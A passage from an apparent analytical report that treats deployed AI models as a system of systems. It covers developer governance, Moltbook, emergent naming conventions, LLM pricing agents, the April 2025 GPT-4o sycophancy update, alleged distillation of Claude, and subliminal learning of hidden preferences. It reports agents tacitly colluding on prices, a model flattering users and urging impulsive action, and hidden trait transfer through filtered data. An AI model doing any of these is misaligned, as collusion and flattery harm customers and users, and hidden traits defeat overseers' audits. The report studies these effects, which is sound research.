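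OpenAI's leadership crisis of November 2023 shows the difference between influence and control. The board dismissed Altman with almost no warning to Microsoft, the company's largest investor, so Microsoft clearly did not run OpenAI. But Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him, most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back in charge within five days. An investor that also supplies a company's computers can make some decisions very damaging for its management, even without the right to veto them.

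The developers are more loosely tied through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to work on the safety of the most capable models. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, and in 2025 the members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum cannot order a member to do anything, so it resembles the Internet Engineering Task Force, Maier's example of a collaborative system's central body. But the Forum is easier to ignore, because a developer that does so can go on selling its models, while a network operator that ignores Internet standards may be unable to exchange traffic with others.

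### Calls for a slower pace and the charge of regulatory capture

Some people inside these companies want a stronger central authority. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call.

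In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law for frontier developers that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

These proposals are evidence of managerial independence, because the developers' leaders would have less need to ask for a law if the developers could easily coordinate. A company that waits 90 days alone gives its rivals time to catch up, and an agreement among competitors to hold back their products could violate US competition law. Amodei's request also suggests that the government lacks a clear legal power to block training, whatever it has done to individual models in private.

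David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to restrain. The worry is reasonable. Audits and resident evaluators are expensive, and a trillion-dollar company can pay for them far more easily than a start-up can. Companies that help write the rules will also know how to meet them. A compulsory wait could also protect the current leaders from each other, since none would have to fear that a rival was using the time to pull ahead.

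But a rule that helps incumbents can also have another purpose. Large airlines, for example, can afford safety inspections more easily than small ones. Amodei's plan covers frontier developers. Sacks's objection would be much more convincing if a law defined that group to include small companies that adapt existing models than if it included only companies that train the strongest models.

The cryptography pause is a poor example of capture, because it hurt the incumbents themselves. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic lost nearly two months to it. A clearance rule would also hurt companies that employ foreign experts, who might lose access to their own research. The joint statement is easier to criticise as capture, since it let two companies present themselves as responsible while requiring little of them beyond a faster upgrade that they needed anyway.

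### How far managerial independence holds

The US developers meet Maier's criterion. They compete for customers, choose what to train and decide when most products are ready. Common investors and government requests limit those choices, but the developers still make them. Binding NSA rules would not change this, since most integrated air defences meet the criterion under a single military command. The developers would fail it only if one owner or government took over their budgets and operations, which is far more than a rule about cryptography research would do.

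Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did not join the accord or the December statements, and none of them belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. They therefore have more managerial independence from the NSA and the American companies than any American company has.

They are less independent of their own government. Since August 2023 Chinese rules have required most public chatbots to pass a security assessment before launch, an open version of the approval that VandeHei says is secret in Washington. They also share investors. In 2024 Alibaba disclosed that it owned about 36% of its rival Moonshot AI. In China, too, the developers are managed separately but under a central authority that can stop a release.

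No authority covers both countries, so the collection as a whole has no central manager and remains closest to the virtual type, even if part of it fits the acknowledged type on some subjects. This limits what a pause in one country can achieve. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. By some estimates, Chinese models are only 90 days behind. Nobody outside the developers can easily check whether that holds for cryptography, but if it does, Anthropic's pause had already used up nearly two-thirds of the lead.

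Open weights weaken national control further. When Airbnb runs an adapted Qwen model on American servers, Airbnb manages the deployment and does not need approval from Alibaba or the Chinese government. The safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI promised on 5 December apply only to their own models, so a person who wants to look for weaknesses in a cipher can download a Chinese model and run it privately, where no developer can add safeguards later.

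## Moltbook and experiments on what emerges when agents interact

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. It looks like Reddit, but people are only supposed to watch. The agents post, comment, mention one another and vote, mostly within topical forums called "submolts". *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) put the number of registered agents at over two million and described the site as the largest known public society of agents. A site of that size seems a good place to look for emergent behaviour, the fourth of Maier's five traits, in deployed models.

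### Who was posting on Moltbook

Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program that turns a language model of the owner's choice into a personal assistant. To sign an agent up for Moltbook, its owner told it to read a page of instructions. The agent then registered itself, and the owner confirmed that it was theirs by posting a code on X. After that, the agent used Moltbook through the site's API, and *Let There Be Claws* (2026) notes that it could do so without further prompting.

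The number of registered agents is a poor measure of how many independent participants Moltbook had. In early February the security company Wiz found the site's database exposed on the internet, with about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents per owner. Most agents also did very little. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analysed the site's first eight months and found about 185,000 active agents, which had written over 4 million posts and 19 million comments. For Maier's purposes the owners matter as much as the agents, because agents with the same owner have the same manager.

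It is also unclear how much of the content came from people. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* states that no human users take part, but Wiz found that a person could post as an agent by sending the site a simple request. An owner could also dictate a post, which would look the same as one the agent wrote unprompted. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* acknowledges the dispute over human presence on the site but still treats Moltbook as a rare chance to observe agents together.

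Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, according to a Reuters story that *Form Without Function* (2026) cites. The site kept running after the sale.

### Patterns that the agents may have brought with them

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced those norms on others. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) reports a result by Wang and colleagues that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. This distribution is more unequal than that of attention or wealth among people.

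These patterns resemble human behaviour, which makes them hard to interpret. Language models are trained on large amounts of forum discussion, so a single agent can write a convincing forum post, including a complaint about someone breaking the rules, without interacting with another agent. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that much of the site may be a thin imitation of social media without sustained exchange, although it allows that agents might be social in ways that differ from human conversation.

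A strict test of emergence must therefore rule out two simpler explanations: that each agent would do the same thing alone, and that the agents behave alike only because they had similar training. For social norms, *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes removing the means by which agents reward or punish one another, to see whether the pattern disappears. It also proposes running the same group many times from similar starting points. If different runs settle on different customs, common training is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it would push every run in the same direction.

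The second check is stricter than emergence requires. Anagnou and Salge give the example of high-speed trading firms, which keep buying faster connections because their rivals do. Every such market ends up in the same race, so Anagnou and Salge don't count the race as a norm. But no firm would join it without rivals, so it is still a product of interaction.

An experiment by Zhu and colleagues, which Anagnou and Salge discuss, shows how a social pattern can fail the test. A model was given a question it could answer correctly on its own, along with wrong answers supposedly from other participants. In many cases it switched to the wrong answer. The other participants were only lines of text, so nobody could reward or punish the model for agreeing. It had apparently learned from human writing to conform.

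Moltbook's voting pattern has a similar problem. A lone agent can't produce an uneven distribution of votes, but thousands of agents with similar tastes could, even without seeing each other's votes. A better experiment would hide the vote counts from some agents and compare their choices with those of the rest. Anagnou and Salge suggest replaying the logs of real systems with some channels between agents cut, which might allow this comparison without rerunning the whole site.

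### How populations of agents agreed on a name

Researchers have much more control in a naming game, in which players score points by choosing the same name without discussing it first. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran the best-known version for language models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). They created populations of 24 agents and repeatedly paired two at random. Each agent picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The researchers showed each agent its own last five games but did not tell it that it belonged to a population.

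Every agent in a population ran on the same model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Meta's Llama. Matches were rare at first, but each population eventually settled on a single letter. This also happened with 200 agents and with a choice of 26 letters.

Different runs settled on different letters, as the strict test requires, but some letters won far more often than others. For two of the Llama models, this was partly because the model already preferred those letters. Populations of Claude agents also favoured certain letters, even though the agents showed no detectable preference on their first move.

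A simpler game with only two letters, Q and M, shows how this can happen. Agents running on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in their first game and about 56% of the time by their third. This shift toward M came from how they responded to failure. An agent that had first played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next in 85% of cases, while an agent with the mirror-image history chose Q in only 45%. As more agents used M, others met it more often and adopted it too.

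So the bias is present in the single agent, but only in how the model responds to certain histories. A tester won't find it by asking a model with no history to pick a letter, but could find it by inventing many histories and recording the model's responses. The tester could then calculate what a population would do without running one.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) measured how each of four models responded to every possible memory in a two-word game, then used the results to simulate populations of many sizes. Interaction could strengthen or reverse a model's initial preference, or create one where there had been none. Given the words "straight" and "gay", for example, a single Llama agent leaned towards "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

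Larger populations were also more predictable. Above a certain number of agents, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. That number ranged from two to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. By Anagnou and Salge's definition, the larger populations no longer have a norm, because they can't reach any other outcome from the same start. The reversals are still good evidence of emergence, because the group ends up with the word that its members initially liked less. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found a related effect in groups of 20 to 500 agents that shared opinions. As groups grew, the majority's influence held steady or increased slightly, while the model's own leaning mattered less.

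### Could training explain the conventions?

The main objection to the naming-game result is that the models had already learned how the game should end. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) gave 14 models the instructions and asked what the instructions described. Most models identified a coordination game in which a player should repeat a successful choice. Many also predicted that the players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg concluded that the agents might simply be reproducing published research, and that disguising the game would probably not prevent this because a model can recognise its structure.

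In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) argue that an agent cannot work out which letter will win just from knowing the game. Every model they asked answered that it was facing a single opponent. The sensible strategy against a single opponent is to stick with the first letter that works. If all 24 agents did so, different pairs would hold on to different letters and the population would never agree.

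Other evidence came from agents programmed always to use a rival letter. A large enough group of these agents could overturn an established convention. The size needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the population, depending on the model and the letter. A model that was only reciting the expected ending would have kept the old convention.

Training can't easily explain why different runs end with different letters, so the reply is convincing about the choice of letter. It is less convincing about convergence, because training probably does explain why agents look for a match and repeat what worked.

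Other naming games, however, fail the test. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) ran a version with ten names. In five models, all of the first twenty interactions were matches, always on the same name. The agents had no time to influence one another and had started with the same preference. Anyone who looked only at the final agreement would have mistaken it for a convention.

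All the naming games described so far used one model per population. *KoAGE* (2026), a study of how language models learn and coin Korean words, also mixed four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The mixed groups produced 31 shared names in 32 sessions and did about as well as the best single-model groups. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3 Flash proposed 25 of the 31 names, either because they were better at getting names accepted or because they proposed more of them.

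This suggests that conventions can spread from one developer's model to another's, but the study used a low standard, counting a name as shared if two agents gave the same label in interviews at the end. Some models in the wider study used descriptive phrases as labels, and two agents might choose the same phrase independently.

### Pricing agents that avoided competition

When competing sellers share a reluctance to cut prices, customers pay more. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest colluding. The agents could not message each other, but each saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profit, and could leave notes for its next turn.

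In this market, each unit cost 1.00 to make. The competitive price, at which neither firm could gain by changing its price alone, was 1.47. A single owner of both firms would have charged 1.92. Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and prices ended up above the competitive level with both. Prices averaged about 1.69 when the instructions pointed out that a lower price usually sells more, and were higher when the instructions stressed profit instead. A repeat in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, gave an average of 1.79.

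High prices alone do not prove emergence. In all 12 runs, a GPT-4 agent with no competitor to collude with also learned to charge the most profitable price. Only an agent with a rival can decline to undercut, giving up the extra money a lower price would bring in immediately.

Fish and colleagues found some evidence of this. When one agent lowered its price, the other tended to follow, but only slightly. With the profit-focused instructions, a ten-cent cut was followed by a cut of about one cent from the rival in the next round. The researchers also returned to an earlier point in the experiment and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set its prices higher by about 5% of the difference between cost and the monopoly price. The prospect of a rival's response therefore seems to have affected its decisions.

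Common training is harder to rule out as the cause here than in the naming game. Fish and colleagues note that two copies of GPT-4 may keep prices high because both were trained on the same economics texts, including papers on how firms collude. They still got high prices when they gave the two firms different instructions, but both firms used the same model.

### Markets with several developers' models

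Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested eleven combinations of models in a similar market with four sellers, running each combination 20 times for 200 rounds. The models were the cheapest that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek offered, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. In the table, 0% is the profit sellers would make at the competitive price, and 100% is the profit of a monopoly.

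| Four sellers | Average profit on this scale | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|
| All Gemini | 72% | 19 of 20 |
| All Claude | 79% | 19 of 20 |
| All DeepSeek | 24% | 14 of 20 |
| All GPT | −15% | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 16 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 35% | 1 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −4% | 3 of 20 |
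| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −11% | 2 of 20 |
| One of each | 2% | 5 of 20 |

When all four sellers ran on GPT, their prices usually drifted so high that customers stopped buying. The GPT sellers therefore made little profit, even though they were not competing hard.

Some of the high prices clearly came from the individual models. Every Gemini agent opened at exactly 3.00 and every Claude agent at exactly 2.50, before either had seen a rival's price. In four of the all-Gemini runs, the price settled at the opening price of 3.00. That was well above the monopoly price of 2.05 and earned the sellers less than half what they would have made by competing. In their notes, the agents described this as stable cooperation. As with the models that agreed on a name from the first move, a shared starting point probably explains most of the agreement.

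The DeepSeek sellers provide better evidence of emergence. When they competed only with each other, they charged 1.51 on average and their profit was 24% on Lee's scale. In a market with two Gemini sellers, they charged 1.79 and their profit was 87%. Their higher prices are stronger evidence than their higher profit, because any seller earns more when its rivals charge more. Common training can't explain why the same model priced so differently alongside another developer's model.

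The agents did not need to make or enforce an agreement. Gemini started high and stopped lowering its price after about 30 rounds. DeepSeek stayed six cents below it and took more of the customers. Gemini cut its price after only about a fifth of new undercuts. It raised prices for the whole market, but DeepSeek earned more from the higher prices.

Lee's results are less certain for any particular combination of models. None of the seven mixed markets differed reliably from its single-model counterparts on the main statistical test once Lee corrected for making seven comparisons. The fall in profits in the market with one of each model was the best supported, since it passed a second test and was nearly the same on both days of the experiment. Larger models with more time to reason might behave differently.

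Other studies disagree about how mixing different models affects collusion. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which mixed pairs of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that differences between agents usually weaken collusion, but that pairing a large model with a small one can strengthen it when the small one follows the large one's lead. The average effect of mixing remains unsettled, and it may not be useful if the result depends so much on which models are paired.

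Some evidence also comes from real markets, though it concerns older pricing software. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that where two stations competed locally, margins rose only after both had adopted such software. One would expect this if interaction matters.

### How many deployed agents interact

Experiments of this kind would matter little if companies never let their agents interact. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, asked people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups what they were using. It reported in August 2026, in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, that organisations had several agents but rarely designed them to coordinate, and were not deliberately connecting them across different parts of the business.

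The exceptions were limited. Some coding tools start several worker agents and divide a task among them. Some customer-service systems pass a query from one agent to a specialist, but often only one agent is active at a time, and it receives the full original request. A single handover leaves little room for a convention to develop. Agents working for different employees may also come across each other's changes in a shared document, calendar or codebase.

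The institute thanks only ten people for these consultations and calls its account a snapshot of a fast-moving market. It also looked mainly at organisations. Consumers can connect an agent to almost anything without approval from a compliance department, and their agents have begun to use companies' customer services.

Connections that nobody set up deliberately also matter. The agents in the pricing experiments were linked only by the prices they could see. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI pricing tools. If two airlines use such tools and each tool responds to the other airline's fares, the tools interact even though neither company has connected them. A survey that asked each airline about multi-agent systems could miss this interaction.

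Emergent behaviour is therefore established for agents that repeatedly see and respond to one another's actions, whether they exchange messages or only prices. The evidence is strongest when all the agents run on one model, though Lee's markets also provide evidence for models from different developers. Agents interacted on Moltbook, but nobody has separated the effects of that interaction from those of training and human prompting. The experiments did not test slower links, such as one developer's model learning from text published by another developer's model. Models that run side by side without interacting can't have emergent behaviour, however similar their answers. Emergent behaviour has not been shown for the collection of deployed models as a whole, though some small groups of agents within it probably have it.

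## Copies, updates and descendants of one model

The fifth trait, evolutionary development, is the constant change of a system's parts and purposes. One of Maier's examples is phone calls over the Internet, which groups added without help from the engineers who maintain the network's basic protocols or the companies that sell connections.

AI models change at least as readily. OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model in May 2024 and over the next year released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT. Developers also keep adding and retiring models, so the collection is never finished. But Maier's trait doesn't cover how the new parts descend from the old ones. An update can change every copy of a model within a day or two, and many new models start from an older model's weights or are trained on its answers.

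### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT's users on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, and OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that one default personality could not suit them all.

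OpenAI updates a model like this by training it on examples of good answers and then applying reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked helpful on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

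OpenAI tested the combined model before release. It scored well on the standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. No test measured sycophancy, however, and OpenAI released the model.

OpenAI fixed the problem quickly. It watched the new version for two days, then changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, late on Sunday 27 April. This reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got it back first, and Sam Altman said paying users would follow later on 29 April (The Decoder, 2025).

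### Why a thousand copies count as one constituent

Suppose a thousand computers run GPT-4o for ChatGPT. Each copy passes Maier's test of operational independence, because it can answer questions while all the others are switched off. The copies fail the test of managerial independence because, unlike the parts of most air defence networks, they have no managers of their own. OpenAI trains, runs and replaces all of them for the same purpose. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* uses the term "singular governance" for agents that one organisation governs and can change without anyone else's agreement. OpenAI's control over its copies explains how GPT-4o's flattery spread to so many people and how the company could remove it in a day.

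Copies of one model remain a single constituent when other companies build products on it. A bank's help desk and a hospital's note-taking software are independent of each other in both of Maier's senses, even if they reach the same model through an API. But the copies of the model they use are not independent, because one developer decides how they behave and when to retire them.

Extra copies let a developer serve more people, but they are a poor source of second opinions. Suppose three models each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong only when at least two err on the same question, which happens 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If all three always fail on the same questions, the vote is wrong 10% of the time, the same as one model alone.

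Language models choose their words partly at random, so two copies of one model can answer the same question differently, and a vote among copies can remove some random errors. It can't remove an error that the shared weights make likely. For example, GPT-4o tended to flatter users in April 2025, so ten copies shown the same bad business plan would probably all have praised it.

Instructions also affect how a model behaves. OpenAI's new system prompt reduced the model's flattery without a change to the weights, so a bank with strict instructions might have had less trouble than a bank with none. But both banks would have started with the same tendency and would have had to notice it before writing instructions against it.

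### When anyone can run the same weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can run and manage identical copies of it. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and said it would release the weights on 27 July. Until then, outside developers could not inspect, modify or run the model themselves (Axios, *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026), so Moonshot was in charge of every copy, as OpenAI was with GPT-4o.

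Companies that run open weights on their own computers can meet both of Maier's criteria, as Airbnb does with its adapted Qwen models. Airbnb also has some protection against an update like the one in April 2025, because Alibaba can't remotely change Airbnb's copies.

The number of independent operators may be smaller than the number of companies that use a model. *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* (Ji and Pedone, 2026) quotes an expert who says Kimi K3 is so large that running it well takes racks of Nvidia chips, at $4 million to $6 million per rack. Many companies would have to pay a cloud provider to run it for them. If most of them chose the same few providers, those providers would manage most of the copies.

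Operators that are managed independently can still share a flaw in the weights. If Moonshot had accidentally trained Kimi K3 to approve a certain kind of unsafe code, every company that downloaded the model would have received the same flaw, however carefully it ran its own computers. Some might accidentally remove the flaw while adapting the model, and others might never use the model for code. The rest would make the same mistake without ever having contacted each other. This example is hypothetical and is inferred from how copying works.

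The developer also can't take the copies back. It can publish a corrected model, but it can't make anyone install it, and a company that has adapted the old weights would have to repeat that work on the new ones. Marketing AI Institute quotes the commentator Roetzer as saying of the flattering GPT-4o, "If this was an open source model, you can't roll these things back." That is slightly too strong, because an operator can restore an earlier version if it has kept one.

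A design fault in one type of aircraft can affect airlines that are independent businesses, just as a fault in a model can affect separate organisations that run copies of it. A regulator can ground the aircraft because it has a register of who owns them, but nobody has such a register for downloaded weights.

Maier warned that people who build systems of systems often overestimate their control over how those systems evolve. OpenAI, however, did control how GPT-4o evolved. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of this control, and a government that later wanted every copy fixed would have to persuade or compel each operator separately.

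### Training on another model's answers

Developers can also pass on a model's behaviour without copying its weights. In distillation, they give a "teacher" model a large set of questions or tasks and train a "student" model to imitate its answers. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. Developers often distil their own models, but anyone who can buy access to a rival's model can also collect its answers.

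On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It alleges that they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges, of which MiniMax collected over 13 million, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. They mainly wanted Claude's abilities in coding, reasoning and tool use. DeepSeek, for example, gave Claude finished answers and asked it to write out the reasoning behind them, which produced worked examples for a student model to copy.

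Anthropic says it caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. If so, one developer's update changed a rival's training data within a day, although the two companies had not agreed to exchange anything.

Outsiders can't easily check these claims, because the evidence consists mostly of internet addresses, payment details and other account records. Anthropic also has an interest in the dispute, since it competes with the companies it accused and used the allegations to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Lichtenberg (2026) describes a years-old debate about where fraud ends and standard practice begins.

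None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the allegations. American officials later accused Moonshot of distilling US models to build Kimi K3, and in July 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the US actions "lack any actual evidence" and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation of the statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

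On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. The ministry replied the next day that distillation was a neutral technique that developers everywhere used. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, object that the advisory contained no evidence. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* says it was detailed enough to list which American models each company targeted. Both descriptions could be accurate, since an advisory can list the targeted models without giving evidence for the accusation.

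Anthropic made larger claims that month in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes campaigns by seven Chinese developers since February. The largest was Alibaba's, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July, and Anthropic says that Claude's answers helped to train three generations of Qwen. It also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own, with Moonshot forwarding almost 300,000 requests over ten days. A company that used Moonshot's Kimi to check Claude's work during those days might sometimes have received Claude's answers instead of Kimi's.

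Models can also inherit traits from each other through an intermediate model. According to Fortune (2026), the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early training data for its Inkling model. If Moonshot had trained K2.5 on Claude's answers, some of Claude's habits could have passed through K2.5 to Inkling. That would depend on which answers Moonshot used and how much of their influence survived a second round of training.

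It is not obvious what a student model inherits from its teacher. Anthropic says that distillation transfers general reasoning ability but not the safeguards that prevent misuse. The loss of safeguards is partly unsurprising, because some of Claude's safeguards are separate programs that check its conversations, and a student that imitates only Claude's answers does not receive them. Overseers also have to consider whether a student picks up its teacher's quirks and errors, especially if the developer has removed every visible trace of them from the training data.

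### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a student model can acquire a preference from data that never mentions it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their experiment. They gave a teacher model an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and had it continue lists of numbers like "845, 778, 982". They filtered out any explicit reference to the animal, then fine-tuned a student on the numbers, that is, they trained an existing model a little further. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes shared the teacher's preference. They found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen 2.5.

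In a later experiment, reported in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a copy of Qwen 2.5 instructed to love cats wrote a million number sequences. After training on those sequences, a second copy named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. Qwen without this training named them about 2% of the time in a similar test in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). Meta's Llama 3.1 named cats in none of 1,000 answers before training on the same sequences, and in only a few per cent of its answers afterwards.

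The usual explanation for this gap is that the teacher and student need the same starting weights. A model uses one set of weights for everything it writes, so whatever makes the teacher favour cats may also slightly change which numbers it picks. A student with the same starting weights has the same accidental link between cats and numbers, so training it to imitate the numbers also moves it towards the preference for cats. In a model with different starting weights, those numbers may have no connection with cats. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) adds that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the teacher's text destroys the signal, which suggests that the signal has no meaning a person could read.

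Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, which are trained on general text before any fine-tuning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reported the same result in both directions between Qwen and OLMo, a research model with openly published training data. For example, after training on numbers from an OLMo teacher that favoured tigers, Qwen named tigers in 2.6% of its answers, down from 8.4%.

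The effect extends beyond favourite animals. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a Qwen model to count letters in words with 97.6% accuracy, then collected its answers to unrelated instructions. A fresh copy of Qwen became better at counting letters after training on those answers, though it remained far worse than the first model. Nvidia's Nemotron model did not improve, scoring 9.8% before the training and 9.5% after, although it reached 80.9% when taught letter counting directly.

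### How strict is the need for a common base?

More recent work suggests that a common base model makes subliminal learning much stronger but is not necessary for it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of student models on number sequences, mostly using Pythia, a family of small research models, and compared them with control students, whose teachers had no favourite animal. The gain in the table is the median increase in the probability of naming the teacher's animal, counting only the students that scored higher than every control.

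| Teacher and student | Students that scored higher than every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, training data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

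The preference sometimes passed between unrelated models, more often than chance would explain, but the gain was usually small. Even models with the same starting weights lost most of the effect if they had seen their training data in a different order. A few unrelated pairs showed large gains, including one of 61 points, but the strongest results between different Pythia models often came after such long training that the students became worse at ordinary language.

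Tang and colleagues also question whether the signal is always so obscure. They replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers, keeping only how often the teacher had used each number at the start of a sequence. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia, so the students were partly responding to which numbers were common. It preserved only 5% to 36% in OLMo.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that subliminal learning comes from LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights instead of all the model's weights. But Tang and colleagues found the effect even when they trained all of Pythia's weights, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

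They found more transfer between different models when they used another form of distillation, in which the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next word. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings. This is weaker evidence of a hidden signal, because those probabilities include the one for the word "bear". When the researchers left animal names out of a similar experiment, transfer fell sharply, and almost none remained between one Pythia model and a larger one.

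Preferences seem to pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites an experiment by Draganov and colleagues in which an influence hidden in natural-language text spread to student models from other families. This matters for the alleged copying of Claude because a rival would collect explanations and code rather than lists of random numbers. But prose can also contain ordinary hints that a filter misses, and a student may be learning from those rather than from a hidden signal.

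The number experiments are therefore a poor guide to how much of Claude's character Kimi or Qwen might have acquired. They are more relevant to companies that adapt the same open model. If two firms start from the same version of Qwen and one trains its version on the other's output, the teacher and student share a base model, and hidden preferences pass most easily between such models. Deleting every suspicious sentence from the data might not stop the transfer. The experiments used much smaller models than today's leading ones and mostly tested harmless preferences, so it is hard to say how strongly a habit such as hiding mistakes would transfer.

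### A family tree that Maier's traits do not record

The collection has evolutionary development, since developers and operators constantly add, change and replace models. This trait does not distinguish between parts built separately and parts that descend from the same model. Ten companies that each train a model from scratch on their own data could satisfy all five traits to the same degree as ten companies that each adapt the same version of Qwen. But a flaw in that version of Qwen could reach all ten companies that adapted it, while a flaw in the weights of one model trained from scratch would stay with one company.

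Other kinds of system have this problem too. Ten identical radars in an air defence network would share any design fault, whoever bought them. But common ancestors are likely to be more widespread among AI models, because copying a model takes only a download, while building another radar takes a factory. They are also likely to be harder to find, because a model that has learned from another's answers may show no sign of it.

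Ancestry also helps settle whether two deployments of one model count as one constituent or two. Two companies that run the same open weights are two constituents if an inspector wants to know who can decide to switch a model off, but closer to one if the inspector wants to know how many separate chances there are to avoid a mistake.

The ancestry of a model can be uncertain even when nobody is trying to hide it. Tang and colleagues planned to experiment on some Pythia models that the developers had publicly described as having different starting weights. The starting weights turned out to be the same, so the team had to train two new models.

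## Programs written by rival developers' coding agents that fail together

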